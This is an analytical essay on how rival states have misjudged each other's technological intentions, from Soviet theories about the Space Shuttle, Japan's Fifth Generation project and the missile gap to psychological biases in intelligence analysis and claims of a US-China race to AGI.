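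Next they looked for something the Shuttle did better than ordinary rockets. It lifted cargo poorly, because the orbiter itself made up about two-thirds of the mass that reached orbit, and a throwaway rocket of similar size could carry roughly three times the payload. It also manoeuvred poorly in space. Its one advantage was that its wings let it land as far as 2,040 kilometres to the side of its path when it returned through the atmosphere, against 200 to 500 kilometres for a capsule.

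The Earth turns while a spacecraft circles it, so a vehicle that lands at its launch site after one orbit has to fly a long way sideways. Because the Shuttle was designed to do this, Okhotsimsky and Sikharulidze concluded that its main job was to fly single-orbit missions from Vandenberg, an Air Force base in California. They knew that the same ability would help a crew return early in an emergency, but dismissed this explanation because the Air Force, rather than NASA, had asked for the ability. They calculated that launches from Vandenberg would cross Eastern Europe or the Soviet Union on the first orbit and arrive from the south, while most Soviet early-warning radars faced north. From this they inferred that the Shuttle was probably a bomber or a reconnaissance craft.

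In their bombing scenario, the Shuttle would enter the atmosphere at 110 kilometres, 17 minutes after firing its engines to leave orbit. Four minutes later it would release a nuclear weapon, which would reach Moscow in another three or four minutes. A cloud of ionised gas would hide the Shuttle and the bomb from radar. The Shuttle would then pull out of its dive, fire its engines to climb back above the atmosphere, and glide home to California.

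The Shuttle had no bomb bay. Its cargo doors were on top and could not open during re-entry, a problem the two mathematicians did not address. As evidence for their theory, they cited two single-orbit missions that NASA had studied, 3A and 3B, and said that 3A would pass over Moscow. But NASA had designed both routes to avoid Soviet territory. Sikharulidze may have taken the idea for the dive from his own work, since he had helped plan the return of Soviet lunar spacecraft, which skipped off the atmosphere before their final descent.

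Contrary evidence did not weaken the theory that the Shuttle had a military purpose. European companies had been building a science laboratory for the Shuttle since 1974, but Okhotsimsky and Sikharulidze described such civilian uses as "good cover". They noticed that the Air Force was showing little interest in a rocket stage for moving cargo to higher orbits, and took this as a sign that the Air Force wanted the stage for inspecting or destroying enemy satellites.

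TsNIIMash also started from the Shuttle's impossible savings but inferred a different weapon. Its researchers focused on the 14 tons that the Shuttle could bring back to Earth. They reasoned that the Americans wanted to test large laser and particle-beam weapons in space and would need to bring them home regularly for modification. Two capable institutes thus inferred different weapons from much the same public facts, which suggests that the facts did not point to any particular weapon.

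The suspicion behind these theories had some basis. The Air Force had demanded the long sideways range. Day reports that mission 3B involved fetching a payload of 11,340 kilograms from orbit, the same mass as HEXAGON, a secret American reconnaissance satellite. In late 1976 the trade newspaper *Aerospace Daily* described a proposal by the manufacturer McDonnell Douglas to drop experimental nuclear warheads from the Shuttle over a test range in Alaska. William Perry, then a senior Pentagon official, warned in 1978 that Shuttle launches northwards from Florida could alarm the Soviet Union because they resembled missile launches. Okhotsimsky and Sikharulidze were right that the American military had plans for the Shuttle, but they mistook a secondary purpose for the main one and assumed the most frightening version of it.

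### The myth about Buran

The 1976 report came too late to persuade Soviet leaders to build Buran, their own shuttle, although many writers have claimed that it persuaded them. The Communist Party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers approved Buran by decree on 17 February 1976. The institute printed the first version of the report nine days later, and its director, Mstislav Keldysh, signed it on 24 March.

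The decree, which stayed secret for almost 30 years, confirms that Soviet leaders saw the American Shuttle as a military threat. Its first listed objective is to counter the "likely adversary" in the military use of space. The decree required Buran to carry 30 tons into orbit and 20 tons back, close to the American figures. Yet in June 1974 TsNIIMash and five other institutes had concluded that such a vehicle made little economic sense for the Soviet Union. The leadership chose it to keep pace with the United States, and it consumed a significant part of the Soviet space budget for the next decade or so. Buran made one flight, without a crew, in November 1988.

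The myth came from veterans of the programme. Boris Gubanov, who became chief designer in 1982, wrote in 1998 that the report had led the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev to act, and Sikharulidze repeated the claim in his 2017 memoirs. Emil Popov, who had attended many of the meetings before the decision, denied in a 2005 interview that the report played any part. The historian Asif Siddiqi suggests that officials could have circulated it to strengthen support for a decision already made. Gleb Lozino-Lozinsky, whose bureau was to build Buran's airframe, called the report "nonsense".

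### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In October 1981, at an international conference in Tokyo, Japan announced a ten-year project to develop a "fifth generation" of computers. The machines would run many processors in parallel and use logical inference to handle knowledge, and the planners hoped people would be able to talk to them. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which Western observers credited with Japan's post-war economic success, organised the project. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, puts the planned budget at $500 million.

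*The Fifth Generation* (1983), by the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck, gave the best-known interpretation. Feigenbaum had pioneered expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists, and the Japanese planners had consulted him. According to Garvey, the book argued that knowledge would soon matter more than raw materials to a nation's wealth, so Japan, which had few raw materials, had to dominate computing. The book therefore saw a national AI project as a bid to become the world's leading industrial power, which might reduce the United States to "the first great postindustrial agrarian society".

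This argument rests almost entirely on premises about the world economy and Japan's geography, which would have led to the same conclusion whatever computing project MITI had announced. Evidence about the project's staff, budgets and publications could have tested that conclusion, and some of it was available at the time.

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had visited the project's institute, ICOT. In *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*, McCarthy (1983) reported that it employed about 40 people, all under 35 and on three-year loans from Japanese computer companies. He expected it to succeed in building parallel machines. But when he asked who was working on common-sense reasoning, which some of the project's goals required, he was told "no-one". He also had a milder explanation for the project, that it was an attempt to end what many people, including many Japanese,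 saw as Japan's excessive reliance on imported science. He objected to language implying that only one country's computer industry could survive.

Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, who had written the early chatbot ELIZA, reviewed Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book in The New York Review of Books in October 1983. He recalled that two leading American researchers had announced in 1958 that machines could already think, learn and create, so Japan's ambitions resembled an earlier American boast. He expected the Japanese project to produce some remarkable hardware, but nothing radically ahead of American designs. He said little about Japan's motives and more about American ones. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had promised compelling reasons besides defence for a rival American project, and he found none in the 40 pages that followed.

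In 1987, J. Marshall Unger, a linguist at the University of Hawaii, proposed a quite different motive for the Fifth Generation project. Written Japanese combines thousands of Chinese characters, called kanji, with two sets of phonetic signs, and computers of the time handled it awkwardly. Unger thought Japan launched the project to solve this problem without reforming its script. In chapter 3 of *The Fifth Generation Fallacy*, he argues that people could enter Japanese in roman letters at almost no cost, but didn't because they believed kanji were necessary.

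In *Reviews (I)*, a largely favourable assessment, Hannas (1988) acknowledged that the project's leaders had never stated this goal in such terms, and that Unger had inferred it from their remarks and priorities. Somers, reviewing *The Fifth Generation Fallacy*, judged the argument "not proven" and found that barely one of the remarks made Unger's point. Most called for computers that beginners could use easily and did not mention kanji. The project also included a good deal of work on vision, speech and the representation of knowledge that had little or nothing to do with writing.

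Unger was partly right, since Garvey lists better Japanese-language interfaces among the project's major goals. But Unger had criticised Feigenbaum and McCorduck for misunderstanding Japan, and then, like them, traced the whole project to a single national need. Somers found the project's extravagant aims less puzzling. He thought the Japanese knew they were asking too much and expected to achieve a lot along the way.

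### The Western reply and the outcome

Western governments and companies responded with research efforts of their own. Thirteen American corporations formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the ten-year, $1 billion Strategic Computing Initiative. Britain put about $500 million into the Alvey programme, and the European Commission's ESPRIT programme received $1.5 billion over five years. Together, the three public programmes had about six times the budget MITI planned for its project.

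Sources disagree about what prompted ESPRIT. Garvey attributes it to the size of the American programme. *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* traces it to the Tokyo conference, where visiting European officials concluded that Japan organised industrial research better than they did and might come to lead the world in computers. The dates make the conference the more likely cause, because European ministers approved a pilot phase of ESPRIT in December 1982, before DARPA had announced its initiative. Public alarm was also high. "If we lose, we are out of the game," the British electronics entrepreneur Sir Clive Sinclair said of the contest in a newspaper article, *Computers that think in Japanese?*

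MITI's project produced less than it had promised. The Los Angeles Times' *'Fifth-Generation Computer' Makes U.S. Debut* reports that the machine its leaders took to Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago in 1989 had 16 processors and could not talk. The team had built another with 64, though the original plan had called for 1,000. By the time the project ended in 1992, it had cost 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers (Ishikawa, 1993, *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*). In *Preface*, a 1992 introduction to a set of evaluations, project leaders Uchida and Fuchi maintained that they had solved most of the technical problems and completed the prototype. But the computer industry had moved in another direction, and MITI offered the software free to anyone.

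MITI probably wanted Japan to lead in computing. Donahue, in *The Next Generation Computer*, describes the Fifth Generation project as an effort to overtake the American industry, and a June 1992 *New York Times* story that Watkins reprints in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* also calls it an attempt to seize the lead. But wanting to lead in a technology is a much weaker aim than planning to dominate the world economy, and Garvey points out that the project concentrated on basic research and had no plans for commercial products.

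The researchers' openness also counts against the more alarming interpretation. Ewing Lusk, one of the hosts at Argonne, said that the Japanese scientists had published all their results in research journals and were "completely open to us". A government hoping to keep a decisive technology for itself would probably not have allowed this. The free software is weaker evidence, because MITI gave it away only after Japanese computer makers turned out not to want it.

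Feigenbaum and McCorduck therefore went wrong when they inferred the purpose of a particular project from Japan's circumstances. They also overrated MITI's competence, treating its announced goals almost as a forecast. Garvey explains their book less charitably. American funding for AI had collapsed in the 1970s, and in Garvey's view Feigenbaum used the Japanese threat to win money that promises could no longer attract. At the Tokyo conference Feigenbaum praised the project and called for more international collaboration. He then toured American computer science departments, at his own expense, to warn them about the project.

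That sequence does look suspicious, but someone sincerely alarmed by the conference might also have paid for such a tour. Garvey's inference about Feigenbaum therefore needs the same caution as Feigenbaum's inference about Japan. Feigenbaum's stake in the answer was a good reason to check his argument, but it can't show whether he believed it.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested the world's first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), the R-7, in August 1957. On 4 October it used a version of the same rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Sputnik 2, which weighed about half a ton, followed a month later. These launches were excellent indices, in Jervis's sense, of Soviet rocket power, because radio amateurs around the world could hear Sputnik's signal and nobody could have faked it. They did not show how many missiles the Soviet Union would build.

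In 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs about a year after the first ones entered service, and 500 within two or three years. The estimate was of what Soviet factories could produce, but politicians and journalists treated it as a forecast and warned of a "missile gap" during which the Soviet Union might destroy American bombers on the ground. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

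Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, tried to confirm these fears. In November 1959 he told journalists that he had visited a factory that had produced 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in one year, and on another occasion he boasted that the country was turning out missiles like sausages. His son Sergei, a missile engineer, later recalled asking how he could make such a claim when the country had only a few missiles. Sergei said his father answered that the important thing was for the Americans to believe it.

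In August 1960, American agencies gave sharply different forecasts of how many missiles there would be in mid-1961. The table compares these forecasts with later findings.

| Source | Soviet ICBMs or launchers in 1961 |
|---|---|
| US Air Force forecast | 200 |
| CIA forecast | 150 |
| US Army and Navy forecast | 50 |
| Joint estimate of September 1961, using satellite photographs | 10 to 25 |
| Operational launch pads, as historians now count them | 4, plus pads at the test range |

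The Air Force, which would receive much of the money for new bombers and missiles, gave the highest figure. Its analysts may have believed that figure, since officers whose job is to prepare for an attack tend to look for signs of one.

The R-7 was a poor weapon. Crews needed many hours to prepare it for launch, it stood on enormous exposed pads, and it burned liquid oxygen, which could not stay in its tanks for long. Khrushchev chose to deploy very few and wait for a better missile. Meanwhile he used the imaginary force to discourage an American attack, to press the West to leave Berlin, and to justify cutting his own army by 1.2 million men, a reduction he announced in January 1960. American analysts were right that the Soviet Union could build a large missile force early, but wrong to assume that it would.

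### What changes when the rival encourages the error

NASA was not trying to convince Moscow that the Shuttle was a bomber, and nobody at MITI wanted Americans to fear an economic takeover, so more information from either would have helped to correct the mistake. Khrushchev, by contrast, needed Americans to stay mistaken, so he had reason to supply misleading evidence and to prevent inspections that would have revealed the truth.

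A boast of this kind is weak evidence of the size of a missile force. The Soviet Union might have boasted to intimidate its rivals if it had 200 missiles, and it had even more reason to boast if it had only four. The likelihood ratio of boasting given a large force rather than a small one was therefore close to 1, or even below it, in which case boasting should have slightly lowered an analyst's estimate. Ten boasts were no better evidence than one because they all came from the same man with the same motive. Soviet secrecy was equally ambiguous, since a country might hide its launch sites to protect them or to conceal how few it had.

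The useful evidence was evidence that Khrushchev could not easily stage. The R-7 missile was so large that it had to travel by rail, so American analysts searched U-2 spy plane photographs for launch sites along railway lines. They found no deployed force, but the planes had covered only part of the country, and the flights ended when Soviet air defences shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960. Some analysts took the lack of sightings to mean that the missiles were somewhere else.

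How much the failure to find sites should have changed analysts' minds depends on how thoroughly the planes had searched. Suppose an analyst thought there was a 50% chance that the force was large, and a 50% chance that the photographs would have caught at least one site if it was. Finding none should then have lowered the probability of a large force to 33%, which was still high enough to justify worry. Corona, a reconnaissance satellite, took its first successful photographs in August 1960. Over the following year, further photographs covered much more territory, and estimates of the force's size fell sharply.

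Some Americans, including President Eisenhower, had doubted the missile gap all along, but Eisenhower could not explain his doubts publicly without revealing the U-2 flights. Secrecy by both Khrushchev and Eisenhower therefore helped the false belief persist. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, and in October his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly described American nuclear superiority.

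The bluff served Khrushchev badly. It helped build American support for a large missile programme, which the Kennedy administration accelerated even after it knew that the United States was ahead. Many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to offset the American lead. A government that exaggerates its strength to deter a rival may persuade the rival to arm faster.

### Comparing the failed steps

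| Case | Observed | Inferred | What was true | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle | Impossible savings, Air Force requirements | The economics hid a weapon | NASA deceived itself about costs, and the military was a secondary customer | From a false claim to a deliberate cover story |
| Fifth Generation | A large national research project | Japan was seeking economic domination | MITI wanted technical leadership and overreached | From national circumstances to one project's purpose |
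| Missile gap | Sputnik, missile tests, boasts | The Soviet Union was building a large force quickly | Khrushchev was hiding weakness | From the ability to build missiles to a decision to build them |

Soviet analysts misread the Shuttle because they rejected what NASA said about its purpose, while Americans made the other two errors by taking MITI's technical goals and Khrushchev's production figures too seriously. A general rule to distrust a rival's statements would have helped with Khrushchev but made the Shuttle mistake worse. Asking whom each statement was meant to persuade would have been more useful. NASA was addressing the White House and Congress, MITI was trying to persuade Japanese companies to lend it their engineers, and Khrushchev was speaking to Washington.

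Analysts of AI releases face a version of Mozzhorin's puzzle whenever a company gives away a model that was expensive to train. If the stated business plan seems unworkable, a government may have another purpose for the model, or the company's managers and investors may be too optimistic. An analyst who omits the second possibility will mistake ordinary bad business judgment for state direction. Many technology companies that hoped to grow first and earn money later have misjudged their prospects without any government involvement.

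The evidence for the three accounts is uneven in quality. Much of the Shuttle story comes from memoirs and interviews, and Gubanov's mistake about Buran shows how unreliable these can be. Mozzhorin spoke about two decades after the events. It is also unclear when his institute made its laser study, so nobody can say whether the study influenced the decree. Historians also do not know what Soviet intelligence services told the leadership about the Shuttle.

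The Fifth Generation project's evaluators had a stake in it. Shapiro (1992), in *Report*, compared the project's closing workshop to "psychological warfare" against the MITI officials present, with one foreign researcher after another praising the project and asking for its institute to continue. Even so, the contributor to *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* who wrote that the perceived threat had stimulated the British and American programmes had little to gain from that claim. Hindsight distorted American memories in the opposite direction. Garvey reports that after the project had disappointed, many in the American computing community claimed never to have taken the threat seriously.

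The American side of the missile gap is the best documented of these cases because the estimates have been declassified. Khrushchev's motives are less certain. The evidence for them comes largely from his dictated memoirs and his son's recollections, and both men had reason to present the bluff as a way of keeping the peace.

These cases cannot show how often rivals misread each other, because historians remember them for being mistakes. Rivals have also drawn correct conclusions from thin evidence, as the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov did in 1942 when he noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. An alarm can also be justified even if an earlier one was false. In *“AI for Social Good” and the First AI Arms Race* (2020), Garvey draws lessons from the Fifth Generation for the contest between the United States and China, but in the 2018 essay he had warned that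 the Chinese threat might have more substance, since the Chinese government had published its aim of leading the world in AI by 2030.

American analysts overestimated the Soviet missile force until 1961, then repeatedly underestimated how fast it would grow later in the 1960s. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed this in 1974 by comparing each year's forecasts with the missiles the Soviet Union went on to deploy.

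## Why do analysts tend to find the intent they expect?

A release rarely shows what its maker hoped to gain from it, so analysts tend to infer the motive from what they already believe about the maker. *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) set out fourteen hypotheses about how states misread one another, which Jervis expanded on in a 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) used similar research to show CIA analysts how their own reasoning could mislead them.

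Knowing about an earlier mistake doesn't remove the problem. As Jervis put it, reversing a famous maxim, "Those who remember the past are condemned to make the opposite mistakes." The American missile estimates of the 1960s may be an example.

### Fitting evidence to belief

Jervis's first hypothesis is that decision-makers fit new information into theories they already hold, especially when the information is ambiguous or they feel sure of the theory. He cited an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people playing cards, some with the colours reversed, such as a red spade. People needed a longer look to identify the odd cards, and at first sometimes mistook them for ordinary ones. Once they had recognised one odd card, they spotted others much faster.

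An analyst who believes that Beijing directs Chinese companies to publish their weights will see Moonshot's release of K3 as part of that plan. When Alibaba kept its strongest models closed earlier in 2026, the same analyst could say that Beijing was holding its best technology in reserve. An observation can raise the probability of a hypothesis only if its absence would have lowered it, so an analyst whose suspicion would have been the same either way learns nothing from the release. In the earlier worked example, publication raised a 30% suspicion of hostile intent to 39%, and a decision to keep the weights private would have cut it to about 10%.

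People also forget that evidence that fits their theory may fit another equally well. In April 1940 the British and Norwegians detected German ships moving towards Norway. They expected the Germans to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic, and the ships' course seemed to confirm this. But the course also fit an invasion of Norway, which the Germans then carried out. Jervis didn't think the mistaken interpretation was foolish, but he thought the people who made it should have been less confident.

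He also didn't think it irrational to keep a theory when some facts didn't fit it. No theory explains everything, and someone who dropped a theory at each anomaly would never learn much. In his view, Winston Churchill was right about Hitler but no more open-minded than Neville Chamberlain, since both men fitted ambiguous news into their existing views. Commentators who correctly predicted the rise of Chinese AI may likewise have reasoned no better than those who missed it.

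People usually err by changing their minds too slowly. In the *Keeping an Open Mind* chapter of his book, Heuer describes Abraham Ben-Zvi's study of five surprise attacks, in which a broad assumption about the enemy prevailed whenever specific warnings conflicted with it. American analysts failed to predict India's 1998 nuclear tests partly because they assumed that fear of American sanctions would deter the new government. An analyst who is sure that chip controls keep Chinese laboratories well behind has a similar reason to dismiss a strong Chinese test result as copying or luck. The dismissal will sometimes be correct, which makes the habit harder to notice.

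Professional training affects what people expect. In one study that Jervis cites, advanced students of police administration saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did. The researchers couldn't say which group was more accurate. A security official and a venture capitalist may likewise interpret the same Chinese model differently, because they have learned to watch for different things.

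### Mirror-imaging

Mirror-imaging means assuming that a rival has the same reasoning, values and organisation as the analyst's own side. Heuer describes it as a way analysts fill gaps in their knowledge, often starting with a phrase such as "if I were running the Indian Government". In 1977 American intelligence agencies found what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many officials, especially those who knew least about the country, dismissed the evidence because they could think of no enemy on whom South Africa could usefully drop a bomb. Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure to predict India's nuclear tests, blamed an "everybody-thinks-like-us mind-set".

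In both cases mirror-imaging made analysts worry too little, but it can also make them worry too much. An American analyst might reason that no sensible company would give away a model that had cost a fortune to train, and conclude that the Chinese government must be behind the release. That reasoning suits a company with enough computing power to serve its customers. Moonshot had too little, so it lost fewer sales by giving K3 away. Soviet engineers made a similar mistake when they assumed that NASA could make the same calculations as they could, and so must have been hiding a weapon.

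Jervis observed that people can accept that a rival is on the opposing team, but find it hard to see that the rival may be "playing an entirely different game". American commentators who see a place on a capability ranking as the goal may assume that every Chinese company has the same goal.

Analysts can't avoid mirror-imaging altogether. If they have no information about how a foreign company makes decisions, their own experience may be all they have to go on. Heuer advises putting little confidence in judgments made this way.

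### Seeing a plan in scattered acts

Centralised-direction bias is the tendency to see a rival's scattered acts as one coordinated plan. Jervis argued that it arises because outsiders see a foreign government's finished policy but little of the bargaining, misunderstanding and disobedience that produced it. They then construct a rational explanation of a kind they know wouldn't fit their own government. The bias affects domestic opponents too. Jervis cites research in which Democrats and Republicans in the House of Representatives each tended to see the other party as more disciplined.

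CIA's *Biases in Perception of Cause and Effect* (1999), another chapter of Heuer's book, adds that evidence of blunders usually arrives late. Speeches and official documents reveal plans immediately, while accidents and quarrels come to light when participants write memoirs or governments open archives. An analyst working with current material therefore overestimates how much was planned.

People also find patterns in chance. During the Second World War, Londoners had various theories about where German bombs fell, and relied on them when choosing where to live. A post-war examination found that the pattern was close to random. AI releases will also coincide with political events by chance. If Chinese developers make 60 notable releases a year on random dates, the chance that at least one falls within a day of any given speech or summit is about 39%. In a year with twelve such occasions,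 between four and five will coincide with a release on average. K3's release on the eve of Xi's speech is therefore less surprising.

In a fuller example, Osaji explains cheap Chinese models by three steps that "China" takes: control, coordination and creation. The control is a set of central limits on where data centres go, which Beijing imposed because local governments had been racing to build badly planned ones. The limits are evidence of real central power, but also of how little the centre had been directing until then. The "creation" is largely private companies' work on more efficient models, including designs that already existed elsewhere. Osaji is probably right that state policy made computing cheaper, but it doesn't follow that the state planned what companies did with it.

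### Character and circumstance

People tend to explain others' behavior by character and their own by circumstances. Heuer attributes this largely to people knowing the pressures on themselves much better than the pressures on others. He thought Soviet leaders would have seen their 1979 invasion of Afghanistan as a response to events in the region, such as the spread of Islamic nationalism, while Americans would have attributed it to the regime's expansionism.

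According to Jervis, people overestimate their own influence when a rival does something welcome, but blame the rival's motives when it does something unwelcome. Heuer quotes an observer of the 1978 and 1979 peace talks between Egypt and Israel who saw this pattern on both sides. Israelis thought that economic trouble and Israeli military strength had forced Egypt to make peace, and that Israel simply preferred peace. Egyptians attributed their own willingness to their peaceful disposition, and Israel's concessions to American pressure.

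Commentators have attributed OpenAI's price cut to its circumstances, but Chinese companies' low prices to the companies' aims. An analyst should ask what pressures a Chinese company faced before considering its aims.

Expertise reduces this bias but may introduce another. After Chinese and Soviet forces clashed on their border in 1969, the CIA's Soviet specialists tended to blame the Chinese for provoking the fighting, while its China specialists tended to blame the Soviets. People who study Chinese companies closely know more about the commercial pressures on them, but may also come to accept the companies' accounts of themselves.

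### What leaders and intelligence services looked at

Historical documents show whether these habits matter when governments judge a dangerous rival. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. The book covers how Britain assessed Nazi Germany before the Second World War and how the Carter and Reagan administrations assessed the Soviet Union.

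Yarhi-Milo tested three explanations of how observers judge an adversary's long-term intentions:

- **Capabilities:** observers look at the size of the adversary's armed forces and whether they are growing.
- **Behaviour:** observers look at costly acts other than arming, such as invading a country, leaving one, or signing a binding treaty.
- **Selective attention:** leaders look at whatever fits their own theories or strikes them vividly, including private conversations that cost the other side nothing, while intelligence services look at what they are best at measuring.

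For each case, Yarhi-Milo checked whether people's views of the adversary changed when its forces or behaviour changed, and what reasons they gave in the documents. The third explanation fitted best.

| Case | What leaders relied on | What intelligence services relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and Germany, 1934–39 | German conduct and statements, and personal impressions of Hitler | German rearmament and the military balance |
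| Carter and the Soviet Union, 1977–80 | Soviet interventions in Africa and Afghanistan | Soviet nuclear and conventional forces |
| Reagan and the Soviet Union, 1985–88 | Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan, domestic reforms, and meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev | Soviet forces and their modernisation |

Leaders who saw the same acts often disagreed about what they meant. In February 1978 Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, sent the president a table sorting Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant. He soon concluded that Soviet involvement in Ethiopia was part of a larger design. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought the Soviet Union was taking opportunities as they arose. He still held that view after the invasion of Afghanistan, which he called an "aberration". Carter changed his mind, partly because he felt the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had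 betrayed an understanding they had reached in person.

Personal impressions could mislead badly. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Chamberlain wrote to his sister that "here was a man who could be relied upon" to keep his word. Reagan also trusted his impressions, and his growing regard for Gorbachev helped convince him that Soviet aims had changed. His defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, did not think the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan or Soviet arms concessions showed any such change. The intelligence agencies kept treating Gorbachev's policies as tactical until mid-1989, about a year after Reagan and his secretary of state had revised their views.

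Yarhi-Milo chose not to judge who was correct, since that would require knowing what the Nazi and Soviet leaders really intended. The intelligence evidence comes from agreed estimates, which can hide disagreement among analysts. In Britain the Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence, so the military chiefs had an obvious reason to count weapons. The study is good evidence of what observers paid attention to, but it covers only three cases, all of democracies judging dictatorships, so it can't show how common the pattern is.

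The estimates also relied on circular reasoning, which could easily recur with AI. American agencies used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet forces, then used those estimates to infer Soviet intentions. An analyst who assumes that China is hiding a large AI programme may raise an estimate of its secret computing power, then cite the estimate as evidence of the programme. AI agencies and testing institutes can measure chips and benchmark scores well, so they may be tempted to use those measurements to judge a rival's purpose. Politicians who meet company founders are more likely to be swayed by the founders.

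### Experiments on costly signals

Archives can't show how someone would have responded to the same evidence if they had held different beliefs. Survey experiments can come closer, because researchers choose what people read. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2020) showed that the cost of an act depends partly on the audience, whereas standard theories of signalling treat it as a property of the act itself. In the two survey experiments on the Iran nuclear agreement described earlier, people who already distrusted Iran gave the same concession less weight.

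Ordinary disagreement is easily mistaken for this effect. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival is sincere, and a colleague thinks 60%. A concession that is three times as likely from a sincere rival as from an insincere one should move them to 43% and 82%. They still disagree, though neither has reasoned badly. But if the sceptic treats the concession as only 1.2 times as likely from a sincere rival, they end at 23%, and the gap grows from 40 points to almost 60.

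Even that doesn't prove bias, since the sceptic may reasonably believe that a dishonest rival would make the same concession to gain time. The sceptic should then be able to name another act that a dishonest rival would avoid. Weinberger never found one, and in 2002, more than a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed, he was still citing Gorbachev's commitment to communism.

Group discussion may not correct this bias. In a large experiment by Kertzer and colleagues, groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed their beliefs less when they received new information. Resolve means willingness to stand firm, which a defensive state can have as well as an aggressive one. Still, the result suggests that a committee's or intelligence agency's first impression of a rival may outweigh later evidence.

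### Is China racing to artificial general intelligence?

All four habits could help to produce a claim found in American debate about China. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes the recommendation as a sign that the idea was gaining influence.

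Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the Commission's report contained no evidence for this. The report did describe heavy state support for AI and other technologies, which is good evidence that Beijing wants to lead in AI. But a government can try to lead by spreading AI through factories, hospitals and the army, without trying to be first to build AGI.

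In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin argues that the two countries are pursuing different goals. He says American laboratories are chasing a finish line, while Chinese companies are deploying "good enough" AI on a huge scale. Critics who make this argument accuse Washington of mirror-imaging. They say that Americans who believe the first country to reach AGI will dominate the world assume that Chinese leaders believe it too. Graylin has spent 35 years building technology businesses in China, so he knows its companies and may have some sympathy with them.

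His most useful evidence is that the Chinese government made its companies seek approval to buy Nvidia's powerful H200 chips after the United States allowed their sale to China. A government trying to reach AGI first would have good reason to let its laboratories buy the best chips. If such a restriction is three times as likely from a government with other priorities as from one in an all-out race, it should lower a 50% probability of that race to 25%. The ratio can't be much higher than that, because a government planning for a longer race might sacrifice some speed now to build up its own chip industry.

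Other evidence supports the claim that Chinese actors want AGI. Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that AGI was DeepSeek's goal. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told investors in February 2025 that pursuing AGI was the company's main goal, and later that year spoke of going beyond it to superintelligence. These statements are evidence against the view that Chinese companies are interested only in practical applications. Ambitious talk helps attract engineers and investors, so it is weaker evidence than spending would be. But the same is true of American laboratories' statements about AGI, which most observers take seriously.

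Evidence about the Chinese leadership is harder to interpret. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policymaking body, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", which includes chatbots that already existed. A translator who expects a race will probably choose the first.

In 2026 the evidence still best supports the narrower claims that several Chinese companies say they are pursuing AGI and that the state wants to lead in AI. Nobody has published good evidence that the state is organising a race to reach AGI first. Graylin puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from 12 to 14 months, but the gap would look the same whether Beijing was directing a race or companies were competing for customers. The Commission has since described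 China as going "all in" on open-source AI, which is compatible with a race to AGI but quite different from a secret Manhattan Project. Osaji, writing in September 2026, thinks Beijing is investing in advanced models but doesn't believe that the country with the strongest one will necessarily dominate.

Even critics of the claim that the state directs Chinese AI can fall into centralised-direction bias. Graylin objects that Washington treats Chinese AI as a state-directed monolith, but he then compares the two countries to hunters, with China sensibly choosing hares while the United States goes after a stag. This comparison treats each country as a single decision-maker, though neither country makes this choice as one. He also concedes that the Chinese state can steer companies when it thinks important national interests are at stake.

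A government that wrongly believes its rival is racing could start a race. Katzke and Futerman argue that governments that understood the dangers of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would prefer mutual restraint to racing, and would race only if they expected others to. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, both racing at 2, and being the only one to hold back at 1. It does better by holding back as long as it thinks the chance that its rival is racing is below 50%. If its analysts wrongly raised that estimate from 40% to 60%, racing would become its better choice, and if it raced, the rival's analysts would have real evidence of a race.

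### How Chinese observers interpret American decisions

Chinese officials and commentators have similarly found hostile intent in American decisions. Yarhi-Milo quotes a report that Chinese officials saw the Obama administration's policies as a "sophisticated ploy to frustrate China's growth". When the United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022, the Commerce Department cited Chinese military uses, but Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning accused Washington of abusing export controls to preserve its technological dominance.

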